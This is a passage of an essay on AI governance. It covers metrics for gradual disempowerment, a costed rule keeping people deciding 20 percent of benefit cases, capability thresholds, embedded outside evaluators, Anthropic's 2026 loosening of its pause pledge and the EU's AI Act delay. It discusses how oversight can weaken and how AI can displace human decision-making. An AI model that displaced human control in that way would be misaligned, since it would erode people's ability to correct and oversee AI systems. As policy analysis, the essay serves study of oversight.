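An outside penalty therefore worked under fairly demanding conditions: the sum was large, no single ally could block the decision, and a rival could credibly promise to recover the money. Even then, the freeze came twelve years after Orbán took office, and the body imposing it sometimes needed his vote.

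### Measuring how much influence people keep

Setting a limit on delegation to AI requires a way to measure it. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much widely consumed content people create and how common close relationships with AI systems are. For politics, it suggests measuring how complex laws have become and how much AI contributes to drafting policy and deciding legal cases.

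These measures would make slow change visible, but they don't establish when to act. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads has the same limitation, because no rule specifies what should happen at any particular level.

A fixed limit could be as simple as a benefit office requiring people to decide at least 20 percent of cases, chosen at random, without seeing the AI system's recommendation. That would preserve some of their skills and show how often their decisions differ from the system's recommendations.

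The difficulty is the cost. Suppose a person's decision costs €50 and an automated one €1. For 1,000 cases a week, full automation costs €1,000 and the 20 percent rule costs

200 × €50 + 800 × €1 = €10,800.

The mixed office is far cheaper than one that uses only people, which would cost €50,000, but a manager could still save about 90 percent of her budget by dropping the rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to get around a limit to grow with the value lost by keeping it, so they think such limits will mostly be stopgaps and will need international coordination to last.

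### Thresholds and outside evaluators

AI companies already set some limits in advance, usually as capability thresholds. A company lists dangerous capabilities and promises particular safeguards if tests show that a model has them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The threshold led to a visible response, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the process and chose the response itself.

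Capability thresholds are also a poor guard against gradual disempowerment, because they measure what a model can do, not how much people have handed over to it. A model that cannot hack a bank might still end up making every decision in a benefit office.

Outside evaluators can look at both. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that in September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Evaluators who stay for months could compare current practice with what they saw when they arrived, which a one-off audit can't do.

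However, METR's examination of Anthropic shows how much such evaluators depend on the company, which redacted much of the most informative evidence. The European Commission could withhold billions from Hungary, but an evaluator who finds a problem can only publish what the company allows, or leave. Fear of losing access might also make evaluators lenient, much as EU leaders had reason to be lenient when they needed Orbán's vote.

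### Two rules that changed in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. A new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

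The EU postponed some of its AI rules five months later. Its AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, to allow effective human oversight, among other duties. Companies that break the rules can face large fines. For most high-risk systems, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

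Both changes may be reasonable revisions. People writing a rule in 2023 could easily have misjudged the AI industry of 2026, and keeping a pledge that makes things worse would be foolish. Anthropic still paused some higher-risk training in August. The EU changed the date for the duties instead of abolishing them, and it is hard to enforce an unfinished standard.

These changes may also be what fixed lines are meant to prevent. The EU moved its deadline six days before it would have taken effect. Anthropic weakened its promise when competition had made pausing a serious disadvantage, which is when the promise would have mattered. If every leading company promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, none of them would have to pause in a close race. The same reasons could also justify further changes, since there will probably still be competitors next year and unfinished standards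 in 2027.

The case for Anthropic's revision is stronger than a president's case for a third term, because a company that keeps its limits may lose ground to competitors without them, while a president who leaves on time is succeeded by someone with the same term limit. That is a reason for rules that bind all the companies at once, but Anthropic's new conditional promise is still less protective than the old one. The EU's delay is easier to defend because elected institutions approved it in public and set new dates, though a second postponement would make it look much worse.

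Rules can be made harder to loosen when they become inconvenient. Members of the US Congress can vote to change their own pay, but the change takes effect only after the next House election. An AI company could promise that any weakening of its safety policy would take effect a year after it was announced, or only with an outside evaluator's consent. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it could not weaken a rule just to release a model that the rule was about to block.
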